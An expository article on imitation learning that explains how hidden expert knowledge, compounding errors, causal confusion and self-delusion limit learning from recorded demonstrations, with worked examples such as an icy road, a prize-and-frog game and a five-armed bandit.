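# Learning to Act from Recorded Demonstrations: Inferring the Intentions Behind Observed Choices

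## Acting from recordings of someone else

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the learner) learns a task from examples of an expert doing it. The expert is usually a person but can be another program. For example, a self-driving car might learn from recordings of human drivers. A driver who expects ice because of the weather forecast might slow down on a stretch of road where none is visible. The recording includes the view through the windscreen and the drop in speed, but not the forecast. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, use this example to introduce a general problem: the expert may know more than the learner, and the recording shows only how the expert acted on that extra knowledge.

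The same stretch of road also appears in recordings from dry days, when drivers took it at full speed. The pictures look alike even though the speeds differ, so a car without the forecast cannot tell which speed is right today, at least until the tyres start to slip.

Companies are now collecting recordings of this sort from people at work. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, where workers wear GoPro cameras and smart glasses. One of them packs aprons into plastic wrapping, and the footage of her hands is meant to train robots to take over the job. A month later, Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, reported on Memories.ai, a startup whose platform has gig workers film such work from their own point of view. The company counts three frontier AI labs among its customers.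 Part of the appeal is avoiding practice on real robots, which, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, uses up time, equipment, energy and often human supervision, and can damage things when an attempt fails. But a camera on a packer captures only her hands and what is in front of them. If a supervisor had told her that morning to set one batch aside, the footage would show her setting it aside but not the reason.

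### What a recording contains

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of an expert's situations and actions. For the driver, a situation might be a camera image and the current speed, and an action might be a setting of the wheel and pedals. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses the word only for recordings that include the actions, and calls recordings of situations alone "observations". Factory video is closer to an observation, since it shows moving hands but not motor commands, which somebody has to work out before a robot can use the video. The missing forecast causes trouble whether or not the actions are recorded, so it is simplest to study it in recordings that include them.

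A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s). The most direct way to obtain one from demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which treats the recordings as an ordinary supervised learning problem: the situation is the input and the expert's action is the correct answer. Training adjusts the policy to minimise

−Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over all the recorded pairs. The quantity is small when the policy gives high probability to what the expert actually did. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the policy ends up matching the frequencies in the recordings. If drivers slowed on one pass in five over a stretch that looks the same every time, the cloned policy slows there with probability one fifth. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, describe cloning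 as a dominant way of training robots to handle objects from camera images.

Learning is *offline* when the learner has only a fixed set of recordings. It takes no actions in the environment while it learns, and it cannot ask the expert questions. All its experience is then *third-person* (seeing what follows someone else's actions) rather than *first-person* (seeing what follows its own).

Robotics researchers often use "first-person" and "third-person" differently, to describe where the camera is. *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2017) is about training from demonstrations seen from a viewpoint other than the learner's own, and a more recent survey, *Learning from Observation* (2025), still sorts demonstrations by viewpoint. By that usage, the footage from the packer's camera would be first-person for a robot with a camera in the same place. It is still third-person in the sense defined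 above, because the hands, and the reasons for moving them, are the packer's.

### What the expert knew and what the expert wanted

θ stands for the *hidden intention*, which is whatever the expert knew or wanted that shaped the choice and is missing from the recording. The notation comes from Pedro Ortega's technical note *How to translate third-person into first-person?* (2024), which uses this one variable for both the relevant state of the world and the expert's preferences, though the two are worth separating.

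*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a numerical example in which a learner uses drone footage of a highway to copy how drivers follow the car in front. Drivers react to that car's tail light, which the footage does not record. In the simplified model, the front car brakes half the time, and the driver accelerates exactly when it does not, which earns the full reward every time. From the footage, the learner can tell only that drivers accelerate half the time, so the cloned policy accelerates at random with probability one half. It matches the recorded frequency of acceleration perfectly but earns only half the expert's reward.

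An expert driver's destination is part of what they want. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) observed that the camera image at an intersection is not enough to determine whether the car should turn left, turn right or go straight on, which depends on the driver's destination. A car trained on such images might learn to turn smoothly and avoid collisions, but it would still "wander the streets", choosing arbitrarily at each junction. They therefore paired each training image with a command such as "turn right at the next intersection". A passenger or navigation system could later give the same commands. This takes the destination out of θ, but the method works only for the parts of θ that somebody thought to record.

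Nine years later, Datres and colleagues still list unobserved factors as one reason the same observation can have several valid actions, along with differing styles and equally good options. They also built a test for this kind of variation and found little of it in standard simulated robot benchmarks. A good score on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle a hidden θ.

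A learner makes different errors depending on whether the recording leaves out what the demonstrator knew or what they wanted. A *confounder* is an unobserved cause that affects both the action and what follows it. Ice is a confounder because it makes tyres slip and, through the forecast, makes the driver slow down. The destination is not a confounder over a single turn of the wheel, because it affects which way the driver steers but not how the car responds. A learner without the forecast can therefore be wrong about what its own actions will do, while one without the destination drives competently to the wrong place.

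Not every confounder belongs to θ. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates the hidden causes that the expert can see from those that nobody sees. In its example of airline tickets, the people who set profit margins know about the season and coming events, which are part of θ but missing from the dataset. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the final prices, but the experts don't know these costs when they set the margin. The costs are therefore not among the experts' reasons and not part of θ.

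Some invented numbers show what the ice does to predictions. Suppose that there is ice on one day in five, that drivers slow down on every icy day and on no other, that a car going fast on ice skids half the time, and that nothing else causes a skid. In the recordings no fast car ever skids, because every fast car is on a dry road, and so P(skid | fast) = 0. Now let the learner's car choose its speed without the forecast. An action that the learner sets itself is an *intervention*, written do(a), and it carries no evidence about θ. For a car that goes fast whatever the weather,

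P(skid | do(fast)) = P(ice) × P(skid | fast, ice) + P(dry) × P(skid | fast, dry) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1.

In the recordings, fast cars never skid, but this car will skid on a tenth of its trips. A million more recordings from the same drivers would still show no fast car skidding, since none of them drives fast on ice. In general, predicting from the recordings weights each possible θ by P(θ | a), its probability given that an expert chose action a. Predicting the result of one's own action requires weighting by P(θ) instead. A car that took its own high speed as evidence of a dry road would be using the wrong weights, an error known as self-delusion.

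### Three situations and a claim about one of them

Ortega's note is about how a learner can turn third-person experience into first-person knowledge. Ortega motivates the problem by contrasting it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its own actions, and remarks that people did not learn most of what they know that way. The note then covers three situations, which differ in the learner's access to θ.

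**The visible context determines θ.** Suppose the recordings included the forecast, or a reading from a road sensor that settles whether there is ice. In Ortega's notation θ = f(c), where c is the context that the learner can see. Once c is known there is nothing left for the expert's choice to reveal, and

P(y | a, c) = P(y | do(a), c),

where y is whatever follows the action. Watching is then as good as acting, and the learner can safely copy what the expert does in each context. According to Ortega the imitation learning literature usually assumes this without saying so. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, likewise describe it as the traditional assumption that the expert and the learner have the same senses, and they add that realistic systems rarely satisfy it.

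**A teacher corrects the learner as it acts.** Ortega compares this to a driving lesson. The student drives and learns first-hand what their own actions lead to, while the instructor tells them which action would have been best.

**Only recordings exist.** There is no instructor and no practice, and the context does not settle θ. This is the position of the car on the icy road, and Ortega calls learning in it "a grand challenge of imitation learning". His claim about it runs as follows. Since θ is in general unobservable and could be anything, the best the learner can do is to propose a *supplied explanation*, ψ, as a proxy for θ, for instance by means of a generative model (one that can produce data resembling the recordings). Ideally ψ would do everything that θ does:

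P(a | ψ) = P(a | θ)  
P(y | a, ψ) = P(y | a, θ)

In the first equation, ψ accounts for the expert's choices, and in the second, for their consequences. On the icy road, ψ could be just a label with two values, one for the days on which drivers slowed and one for the rest, and the learner could assign it without a concept of ice. But the learner would also have to attach the right consequences to each value, and the recordings do not determine them. Drivers might slow at that spot because of forecast ice, a speed camera or a passenger who gets carsick. These reasons explain the slowing equally well but imply different outcomes for a car that keeps its speed. Ortega concludes that the learner has to supply causal information that the data do not contain, and that imitation "cannot work purely based on data".

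The note is a draft. It is labelled "Article under construction", was last modified on 25 December 2024, and still contains a reminder to combine the teacher's case with the recordings-only case. It argues for the claim without a formal proof or an experiment. *Shaking the foundations*, an earlier DeepMind report by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), states that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". It calls learning from a fixed set of demonstrations an open problem and states that the problem would persist even in a dataset containing every possible sequence of interactions, so a shortage of data is not the cause.

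The strength of the claim depends on what counts as an explanation. The claim is hard to dispute if any assumption from outside the recordings counts. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska note that the expert's policy is in general not *identifiable* without further assumptions, meaning that even unlimited data would not single it out. An outside assumption is needed even when the context is visible, because a recording cannot establish that the visible context is complete.

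But Ortega's wording suggests the stronger claim that the learner itself must come up with a stand-in for the expert's reasons, and this could well be false. Vuorio and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, expert demonstrations alone can be enough to identify the right policy. Shao and colleagues' result is more directly relevant. They show that assumptions about the noise in the expert's recorded actions are enough to identify the policy closest to the expert's among those that depend only on the recorded history, even though the expert's hidden variables remain unidentifiable.

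## What plain copying achieves when nothing is hidden

If the recordings include the forecast and the learner sees everything else the expert used, copying is safe in principle. This is the first of Ortega's three situations. Real learners still fall short of the expert because they have a limited number of recordings and an imperfect model. Some of the resulting failures are bad enough that an observer could mistake them for the effects of a hidden intention.

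### How small errors add up

The most direct way to score a policy against n recordings of T steps each is to count disagreements:

error rate = (number of recorded steps where the policy's action differs from the expert's) / nT.

The log loss, −Σ log π(a | s), is a smoother way to score the policy on the same recordings. Both scores measure the policy only in situations the expert encountered. Once the learner is driving, its own actions determine what it sees next. If the car drifts towards the verge, the learner gets a view of the road that no recording contains, because the expert never drifted. Another mistake is then more likely, and would take the car further from anything in the recordings. Researchers call this compounding error.

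Let ε be the error rate in the expert's situations, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. For a learner that trains only on recordings, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical guarantee:

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + εT².

One factor of T appears because a mistake can happen at any of T steps, and the other because a single mistake can spoil up to T steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra loss can reach 0.01 × 100² = 100, the maximum for 100 steps, so a learner that agrees with the expert 99% of the time might fail at every step.

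A learner reaches this limit if it always gets the first of 100 steps wrong, would get the other 99 right from where the expert was, and cannot recover from its first mistake. Its error rate on the recordings is exactly 1%, but it spends the whole run off course. If mistakes instead occur at random, with a 1% chance at each step and no recovery after the first, the learner spends about 37 of the 100 steps off course on average.

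The guarantee is much better for a learner with a low error rate on its own path:

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + uεT.

Here ε is the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If a mistake adds cost only on the step where it happens, u = 1 and the extra cost in the example is at most 1 instead of 100. If it adds five steps' worth of cost, the limit is 5. When even the expert cannot undo a mistake, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. To get a low error rate on its own path, a learner generally needs information about what the expert would do there, which the DAgger algorithm gets by asking the expert.

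### When longer tasks need no extra recordings

The εT² bound is correct, but the error rate per step doesn't measure how the mistakes are spread across runs. An error rate of 1% in runs of 100 steps could mean one mistake in every run, in which case every run may end badly. It could also mean a hundred mistakes in one run out of a hundred, in which case the other 99 are perfect and the average extra loss per run is at most 1.

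*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) therefore bounds the share of runs that contain any mistake. Log loss suits this because summing the log-probabilities over a run gives the log of the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's whole sequence of actions. The proof also uses the fact that the learner's and expert's runs are identical until their first disagreement. This makes the chance of a disagreement at some point in the run the same whether the learner or the expert is in control, so the error on the recordings carries over to the learner's own runs without an extra factor of T.

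Their result for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

lost reward ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward that a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of recordings. The length of the task does not appear. For a learner choosing among a million policies, 1,400 recordings are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, that it loses no more than a tenth of the maximum reward. That holds for runs of 50 steps and for runs of 500. If every step can earn a reward, R itself grows with T, and the loss then grows in proportion to T, which is still much slower than T².

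The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The expert's policy must be among those that the learner can represent.
- The learner must use the same policy, or at least shared parameters, at every step. With a separate rule for each step, the number of candidate policies grows so quickly with T that the old T² dependence returns.
- The expert must be consistent. If the expert sometimes varies the action in the same situation, the error shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. With a reward at every step, the number of recordings needed can again grow as T².

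Foster and colleagues also proved that, under the first two assumptions, no method can improve on this rate for every set of policies, even if it can act in the environment and question the expert. This is the best theoretical argument for plain cloning. However, they constructed exceptions, which they describe as somewhat contrived. In one, a situation the expert never visits reveals which of two policies the expert is using, so a learner that goes there on purpose finds out almost immediately.

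Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theory. They trained copies of expert neural networks to make a simulated two-legged figure walk and to play the Atari game Beamrider, in runs of 50 to 500 steps. They scaled rewards so that the maximum was the same for every run length, and longer runs did not noticeably hurt the copies' performance. Longer sequences did make the copies worse at a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences needing a more complex policy. Each copy had the same architecture as its expert, so it was able to represent the expert's policy. A robot company training on footage of people can't be sure that its network is able to represent the policy those people follow.

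### Why continuous actions are harder

Many robots choose from a continuous range of actions, such as the angle of a joint or a steering wheel. If a learner steers at 2.01 degrees where the expert steered at 2.00, the difference is tiny, but it still counts as an error when only exact matches are correct. The learner will almost never match the expert exactly, however many recordings it has, so the share of its actions that count as errors can stay at 100% even as its steering becomes very accurate. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that both the classical bound and Foster and colleagues' bound need the learner to match the expert exactly. Neither gives a useful guarantee for a consistent expert with continuous actions.

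What matters then is whether tiny errors stay tiny. Suppose an expert reverses a trailer so well that it never swings to either side. The recordings show a straight trailer and a centred steering wheel, but not which way to turn the wheel once the trailer starts to swing. One of Simchowitz and colleagues' examples reduces this kind of problem to one line. Let x be the deviation and u the correction, and suppose that

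next x = ±1.1x + u,

where the sign is a fixed property of the machine that the learner does not know. The expert keeps x at zero, so the recordings contain no corrections to copy. A smooth policy that reacts only to the current deviation behaves like u = kx near zero. Each step then multiplies the deviation by either k + 1.1 or k − 1.1, depending on the sign. Whatever k is, at least one of these numbers has a size of 1.1 or more. A deviation of one millimetre can therefore grow to almost 14 metres in 100 steps.

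The machine in this example drifts off course without any help from the learner. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems, where a deviation would die away if the learner did nothing. They constructed pairs of systems that look identical in the recordings but need different corrections. A policy that copies the expert well on the recorded path destabilises at least one system in the pair. Its extra cost is at least proportional to

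1.05^T × (the error achievable on the recordings),

up to a fixed ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 130. In systems that are unstable on their own, the factor can be 2^T, which passes a thousand after ten steps, and with enough dimensions no method that learns only from such recordings can avoid it.

The result for stable systems assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to actions, and that the policy is smooth, reacts only to the current state, and adds no randomness that depends on that state. It is also a worst-case result, which means that hard problems of this kind exist but a given robot may not face one. For example, Foster and colleagues' walking figure also has continuous actions, and its errors did not grow in this way.

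Dropping any of these restrictions on the policy can help. In simulations of one of the hard stable systems, ordinary cloning got worse at the task during training even as its error on held-out recordings fell. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, did better. They did best when combined with action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time.

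Better recordings can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that even simple cloning keeps errors from growing out of control if the expert's runs are varied enough and the expert reliably corrects deviations. One way to get that variety is to add small random disturbances while the expert works, so that the recordings show recoveries. A follow-up, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), develops both remedies.

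### Choosing the wrong visible cause

A low error on recordings can also mislead when the learner relies on the wrong part of what it sees. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One model sees the road and the dashboard, and another sees the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions well in training, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

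This rule can look good even when it fails in use. In an invented example, a driver brakes five times in 1,000 video frames, for 20 frames each time, and the light lags one frame behind the pedal. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after the stop ends, for a total of ten errors, or 1%. But a car that follows the rule never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking would turn it on.

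In this example, the driver brakes for a pedestrian who is in plain view. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes this as a problem in which the learner has all of the expert's inputs but does not know which of them cause the action. This differs from the icy road example, where the cause is missing from the recording.

De Haan and colleagues compared two learners on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. The learners were identical except that one also received the expert's previous action as an input. Both reached almost zero error on held-out recordings. The learner without the extra input approached the expert's performance as the number of recordings grew, while the other needed many more recordings to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the learner with the extra input predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

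They also cite results by Wang and colleagues (2019) for cars in a realistic video game. A policy given the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one without it (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove only about half as far (144.92 against 268.95) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

Statistical tests on the recordings did not help find the right inputs. A standard method checks whether an input still helps predict the expert's action once the previous situation and action are known. In one of the control tasks, almost no input did, not even those that guided the expert, because the previous situation and action already determine the current situation. De Haan and colleagues instead trained a policy that could work with any subset of the inputs, then found the right subset by running the policy in the environment or by asking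 the expert. This worked within tens of trial runs on the control tasks, but the learner no longer relied on the recordings alone.

Later remedies also use something beyond the original recordings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies that learn to repeat the previous action. Its method works offline but requires prior knowledge that the previous action is the misleading input. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) relies on being able to choose the starting state, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked.

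The problem remains open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and notes that no fix for one form of it has been shown to work for another. Some researchers reject the causal label and blame feedback between a policy's actions and its later inputs, but the failures they describe are the same. The 2026 paper also describes a case in which part of a robot's policy can reproduce its target exactly by copying one of its inputs. More data can't remove that shortcut, because it solves the imitation problem perfectly.

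### Learning from another player's experience

Cloning trains a learner without letting it test what its own actions lead to. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) isolated the effect of this restriction on a different kind of learner. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled their movement developed adequate vision.

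Ostrovski and colleagues trained pairs of programs to play 57 Atari games. Each program estimated how much reward would follow each possible action and picked the action with the highest estimate. In each pair, the active program played 200 rounds of a million steps each. The passive program had the same design but different random starting weights, and it trained on the same batches of the active program's experience, in the same order. It played only when the researchers tested it.

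The passive program generally failed to learn the games properly, although the same data was good enough for the active program. Halfway through training, the two programs rated different actions as best in more than 75% of situations on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive program badly overestimated the value of some actions, and these errors grew during training. In a second version of the experiment, the passive program started as an exact copy of a trained active program. The active program then stopped learning but kept playing to supply data. The copy still got worse quickly in all but the easiest games.

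The passive program probably falls behind because the data contain little information about actions that the active program rarely takes. If the active program overrates such an action, it tries the action, earns less than predicted and lowers its estimate. The passive program never gets that correction. Ostrovski and colleagues also tested whether the gap arose because each program trains partly on its own estimates of future reward. When they gave the passive program the active program's estimates instead, the overestimates disappeared but most of the gap in performance remained. The gap narrowed when the active program took more random actions. A larger store of past experience also helped, but mostly delayed the decline.

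This learner sees rewards, so it is not doing behavioural cloning. It has to judge actions that hardly appear in the data, whereas a clone only has to reproduce the actions that were recorded. The experiment is therefore not direct evidence against cloning, but it does show that a record of rewards is no substitute for acting. Simchowitz and colleagues' later theory supports this, because their exponential lower bounds also apply to offline learners that see rewards.

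### Which of these failures more data can cure

More recordings of the same kind fix compounding error when the actions are discrete and the model can represent the expert. With continuous actions, they can reduce it far too slowly. In one version of Simchowitz and colleagues' hard stable problems, the error on the recordings shrinks as 1/n with n recordings, but running the policy for T steps multiplies it by 1.05^T. A task 100 steps longer therefore needs about 130 times as many recordings to keep the error the same. On such problems, a different type of policy or recordings of the expert recovering from disturbances can help much more.

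More data reduces causal confusion only if it includes moments when the shortcut and the real cause predict different actions, such as the first frame of each stop. If they always predict the same action, a better model will fit the shortcut just as well. Similarly, the passive game player would benefit more from data on actions the active player seldom tries than from more of the same data.

All these failures can occur without a hidden intention. The clones had access to everything that determined the expert's action, and the passive game player received the same screens, actions and rewards as its twin. In principle, recordings of what the expert does in every possible situation, including those reached only through a learner's mistakes, would be enough for a sufficiently flexible clone, but not for the car without a forecast.

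## How a learner mistakes its own actions for evidence

A learner that cannot see the hidden intention θ can try to infer it from what has happened so far. For example, a car without the forecast could go by how well its tyres have gripped over the last few minutes. To do this, its policy must take as input the whole history h of actions and observations, not just the current observation. Behavioural cloning works as before, except that it now trains π(a | h).

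Such a policy predicts recorded drivers very well, partly because their earlier actions are evidence about θ. Someone who has driven slowly along an empty road for ten minutes has probably heard the forecast. But once the learner is driving, the earlier actions in h are its own, and it chose them without the forecast. If it still treats them as evidence about θ, the result is self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues explain it using a game with only three variables.

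### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and θ is the number of the box that holds it. The expert knows θ and opens that box, so the expert always finds the prize. The learner's recordings include which box the expert opened (a) and what was inside (o), but not θ.

The learner has to open a box first. In the recordings, P(a = 1) = ½, so the cloned policy picks a box at random, which is the best any policy can do without knowing θ.

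The error comes when the learner predicts what is in the box it has picked. Suppose it picked box 1. Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) × P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × ½) / ½ = 1,

and therefore

P(prize | a = 1) = 1 × P(θ = 1 | a = 1) + 0 × P(θ = 2 | a = 1) = 1.

The same calculation for box 2 also gives 1, so the learner is certain of a prize whichever box it picks. That would be the right prediction for a box the expert had opened. For the learner's own box it is wrong half the time. The learner picked without knowing θ, so its pick says nothing about θ, and the two boxes remain equally likely:

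P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × P(θ = 1) + 0 × P(θ = 2) = ½.

Ortega's later note writes the difference between the two calculations as a single factor,

R(a, θ) = P(a, θ) / (P(a) × P(θ)),

which is how much an expert's choice of a should raise or lower the probability of θ. In this game R is 2 for the box that the expert opens and 0 for the other one. For the learner's own choices R is always 1.

The recordings do not show that R should be 1. Ortega and colleagues point out that the correct value depends on the order of causes. If the choice of box came first and determined where the prize went, the recordings would look exactly the same. But the learner's own choice would then also settle θ, and the learner would be right to expect a prize every time. To tell the two games apart, the learner has to know whether θ came before the action, which it cannot find out from a list of boxes and their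 contents.

In a single round, the false certainty doesn't hurt the learner's chances, which are one half either way, but it matters if the learner gets a second try. After finding a frog in box 1, a learner that calculated correctly concludes that θ = 2 and opens box 2. The deluded learner had given the frog a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule now requires dividing by zero and gives no usable answer. If the expert sometimes errs, the calculation always gives an answer, but that answer can be badly wrong.

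### Five arms, one of them better

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot-machine arms that pay out with different probabilities, and the player has to find a good one by trying them. Ortega and colleagues use five arms and call the best one θ. It pays out with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows θ but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and each other arm with probability 0.1. Suppose the learner has worked out all these numbers from its recordings but doesn't know θ for the game it is now playing.

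It starts with a belief of 20% in each arm, pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. An unpaid pull has probability 0.25 if arm 3 is the best and 0.75 if it is not. The correct update uses only this:

- arm 3 is best: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05
- one of the other four is best: 4 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.60
- new belief in arm 3: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60) ≈ 8%

A learner that conditions on its own pull also multiplies by the probability that the expert would have pulled arm 3:

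- arm 3 is best: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03
- one of the other four is best: 4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.06
- new belief in arm 3: 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.06) ≈ 33%

The pull paid nothing, yet the learner is more confident in the arm than before. If the pull had paid, the correct belief would be 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20) ≈ 43%, and the deluded belief would be 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.02) ≈ 82%.

A payout multiplies the odds of the pulled arm against any other arm by 3, and a failure to pay divides them by 3. The deluded learner also multiplies them by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 every time it pulls, so an unpaid pull doubles the odds when it should cut them to a third. After five unpaid pulls of the same arm, its belief in that arm is 89%, when it should be 0.1%.

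The learner copies what the expert would do, so it pulls an arm with probability 0.1 + 0.5 × (its belief in that arm). After one unrewarded pull, the deluded learner repeats the pull 27% of the time, while a learner that updates correctly does so 14% of the time. The deluded learner then treats the repeat as further evidence for that arm. Once it is almost sure of a wrong arm, its odds for that arm against the best one grow by a factor of about 1.7 per round (a geometric average). With the correct update, they would shrink by about a third per round.

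Ortega and colleagues ran each kind of learner three times, for 20 pulls each. Arm 1 was the best arm.

| Own pulls counted as evidence | Own pulls treated as interventions |
|---|---|
| 34333 33333 33333 33333 | 14431 11531 11411 11111 |
| 21212 11111 11111 11111 | 54534 53323 11155 11111 |
| 55222 25241 22222 22225 | 21115 45414 51111 14111 |

Two of the three deluded learners settled on a wrong arm. In the top run, arm 3 paid on its first pull but on only 4 of the next 18. If an expert had made those pulls, they would favour arm 3 over arm 1 by about 31 billion to one. Because the learner made them itself, only the payouts count as evidence, and they favour arm 1 over arm 3 by about 20,000 to one, even though the learner never tried arm 1. In the bottom run, the learner tried arm 1 once and was paid, but went straight back to arm 2.

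The learners on the right try more arms at first, then mostly pull arm 1. In effect, they draw a random guess at θ in proportion to their current belief, then act as the expert would if that guess were true. This is Thompson sampling, a long-established method for bandits, and under broad conditions it converges to the expert's behaviour. Vuorio and colleagues caution that it may not be the quickest way to find θ, because it never tries an arm just to gain information.

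Six short runs only illustrate the calculation. Vuorio and colleagues tested whether a trained network makes the same mistake. They cloned this expert with a recurrent neural network, which can remember earlier pulls, and generated new expert games for every training step so that it could not run short of data. The network's choices closely matched the deluded calculation on both the expert's games and its own, and it did much worse than the expert on its own games. The better a network fits the recordings, the closer it comes to P(a | h), which is the deluded policy.

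The bandit learner is right to treat an expert's pull as good evidence about the best arm. It goes wrong only when it treats its own pulls the same way. The car that braked whenever its dashboard light was on had a different fault. It had misread the drivers, who were braking for pedestrians.

### When the error is small and when it is large

In the bandit, each pull gives the deluded learner false evidence worth a factor of 6 and true evidence worth a factor of 3. The size of the error depends on how these two factors compare.

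Suppose the expert pulls the best arm 99% of the time, and the arms hardly differ: the best pays with probability 0.55 and the others with probability 0.45. When the learner pulls an arm and gets no payout, treating its own pull as evidence multiplies the odds that the arm is best by 396, while the missing payout divides them by only 1.2. After one such pull, the deluded learner's belief that the arm is best is 99%, when it should be 17%. Suppose instead that the expert pulls the best arm only 30% of the time, and the arms pay with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. After one unpaid pull, the deluded learner's belief is 0.4% and the correct belief is 0.3%, so the mistake hardly matters.

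Vuorio and colleagues varied the randomness of the expert and of the payouts across their full range. The deluded policy matched the expert only when the expert was more random than the payouts. This is a problem for anyone collecting demonstrations, because a consistent expert is usually an advantage. For instance, Foster and colleagues' guarantees for plain cloning are better when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation.

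The error is also large when θ affects the expert's behaviour all the time but has visible effects on the environment only occasionally. A driver who expects ice on one bridge might drive slowly for the whole journey. Until it reaches the bridge, a learner with a memory can infer the road's condition only from its own speed, so if it happened to start fast, it will assign a high probability to the road being dry by the time it arrives.

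At the other extreme, the observations reveal θ early. Ortega and colleagues expect this to be common, because a detailed enough camera image often shows which task is under way, and they conclude that self-delusion may have little effect in many practical domains. It disappears if the expert has no information hidden from the learner. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test of this. Its expert for a set of bandits was UCB, a standard algorithm that picks arms using only the pulls and payouts so far. A language model trained to copy 32,000 of UCB's games did about as well as UCB. Cloning worked here, unlike on Ortega and colleagues' bandit, because the model could see all the information UCB used.

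Robots and vehicles probably fall between these extremes. Vuorio and colleagues also tried three simulated control tasks. In one, a lunar-landing game, θ determined whether the left and right engine controls were swapped, and only the expert knew. Plain cloning did much worse than an otherwise identical learner that could see θ. But they had made all three tasks somewhat noisy, so that the expert's actions were a clearer clue to θ than the world's responses. The results show that the error can occur in continuous control, but they don't measure how often it does.

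### When θ is only a preference

In both worked examples, θ determines how the world responds, because it sets where the prize is or which arm pays best. But Ortega's θ also covers what the expert wanted, which need not affect how the world responds. Suppose all five arms pay equally often and θ is the arm this expert likes. The expert still pulls that arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

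In the recordings, the probability of a complete run is a product with one term for each step,

P(a | h) × P(o | h, a).

When the clone acts, the first factor stays the same, because P(a | h) is what it learned. The second becomes the probability of o when the learner itself sets the actions. In general this is different. A recorded pull in the original bandit pays with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55, whereas the learner's first pull pays with probability 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35. But if θ has no effect on how the world responds, then

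P(o | h, a, θ) = P(o | h, a) for every θ.

How the learner weights the possible values of θ doesn't affect the average, because the numbers being averaged are identical. Both factors then agree at every step, so the products also agree, and the clone produces every possible run exactly as often as the experts do.

Counting its own actions as evidence now keeps the learner consistent. After its first pull, it is 60% confident that this arm is the favourite, so it pulls the arm again with probability 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. An expert's second pull matches the first with the same probability, 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.4. In effect, the learner picks a favourite and sticks to it. The fix for the original bandit would make this learner worse, because payouts give no information about which arm is the favourite. A learner that ignored its own pulls would stay at 20% for every arm and pull at random for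 ever, which no expert does.

The result holds only for an exact clone that reads the full history. A learner with a short memory could forget what it was doing and change purpose halfway. A learner with no memory chooses afresh each time, like Codevilla and colleagues' car, which wandered from junction to junction.

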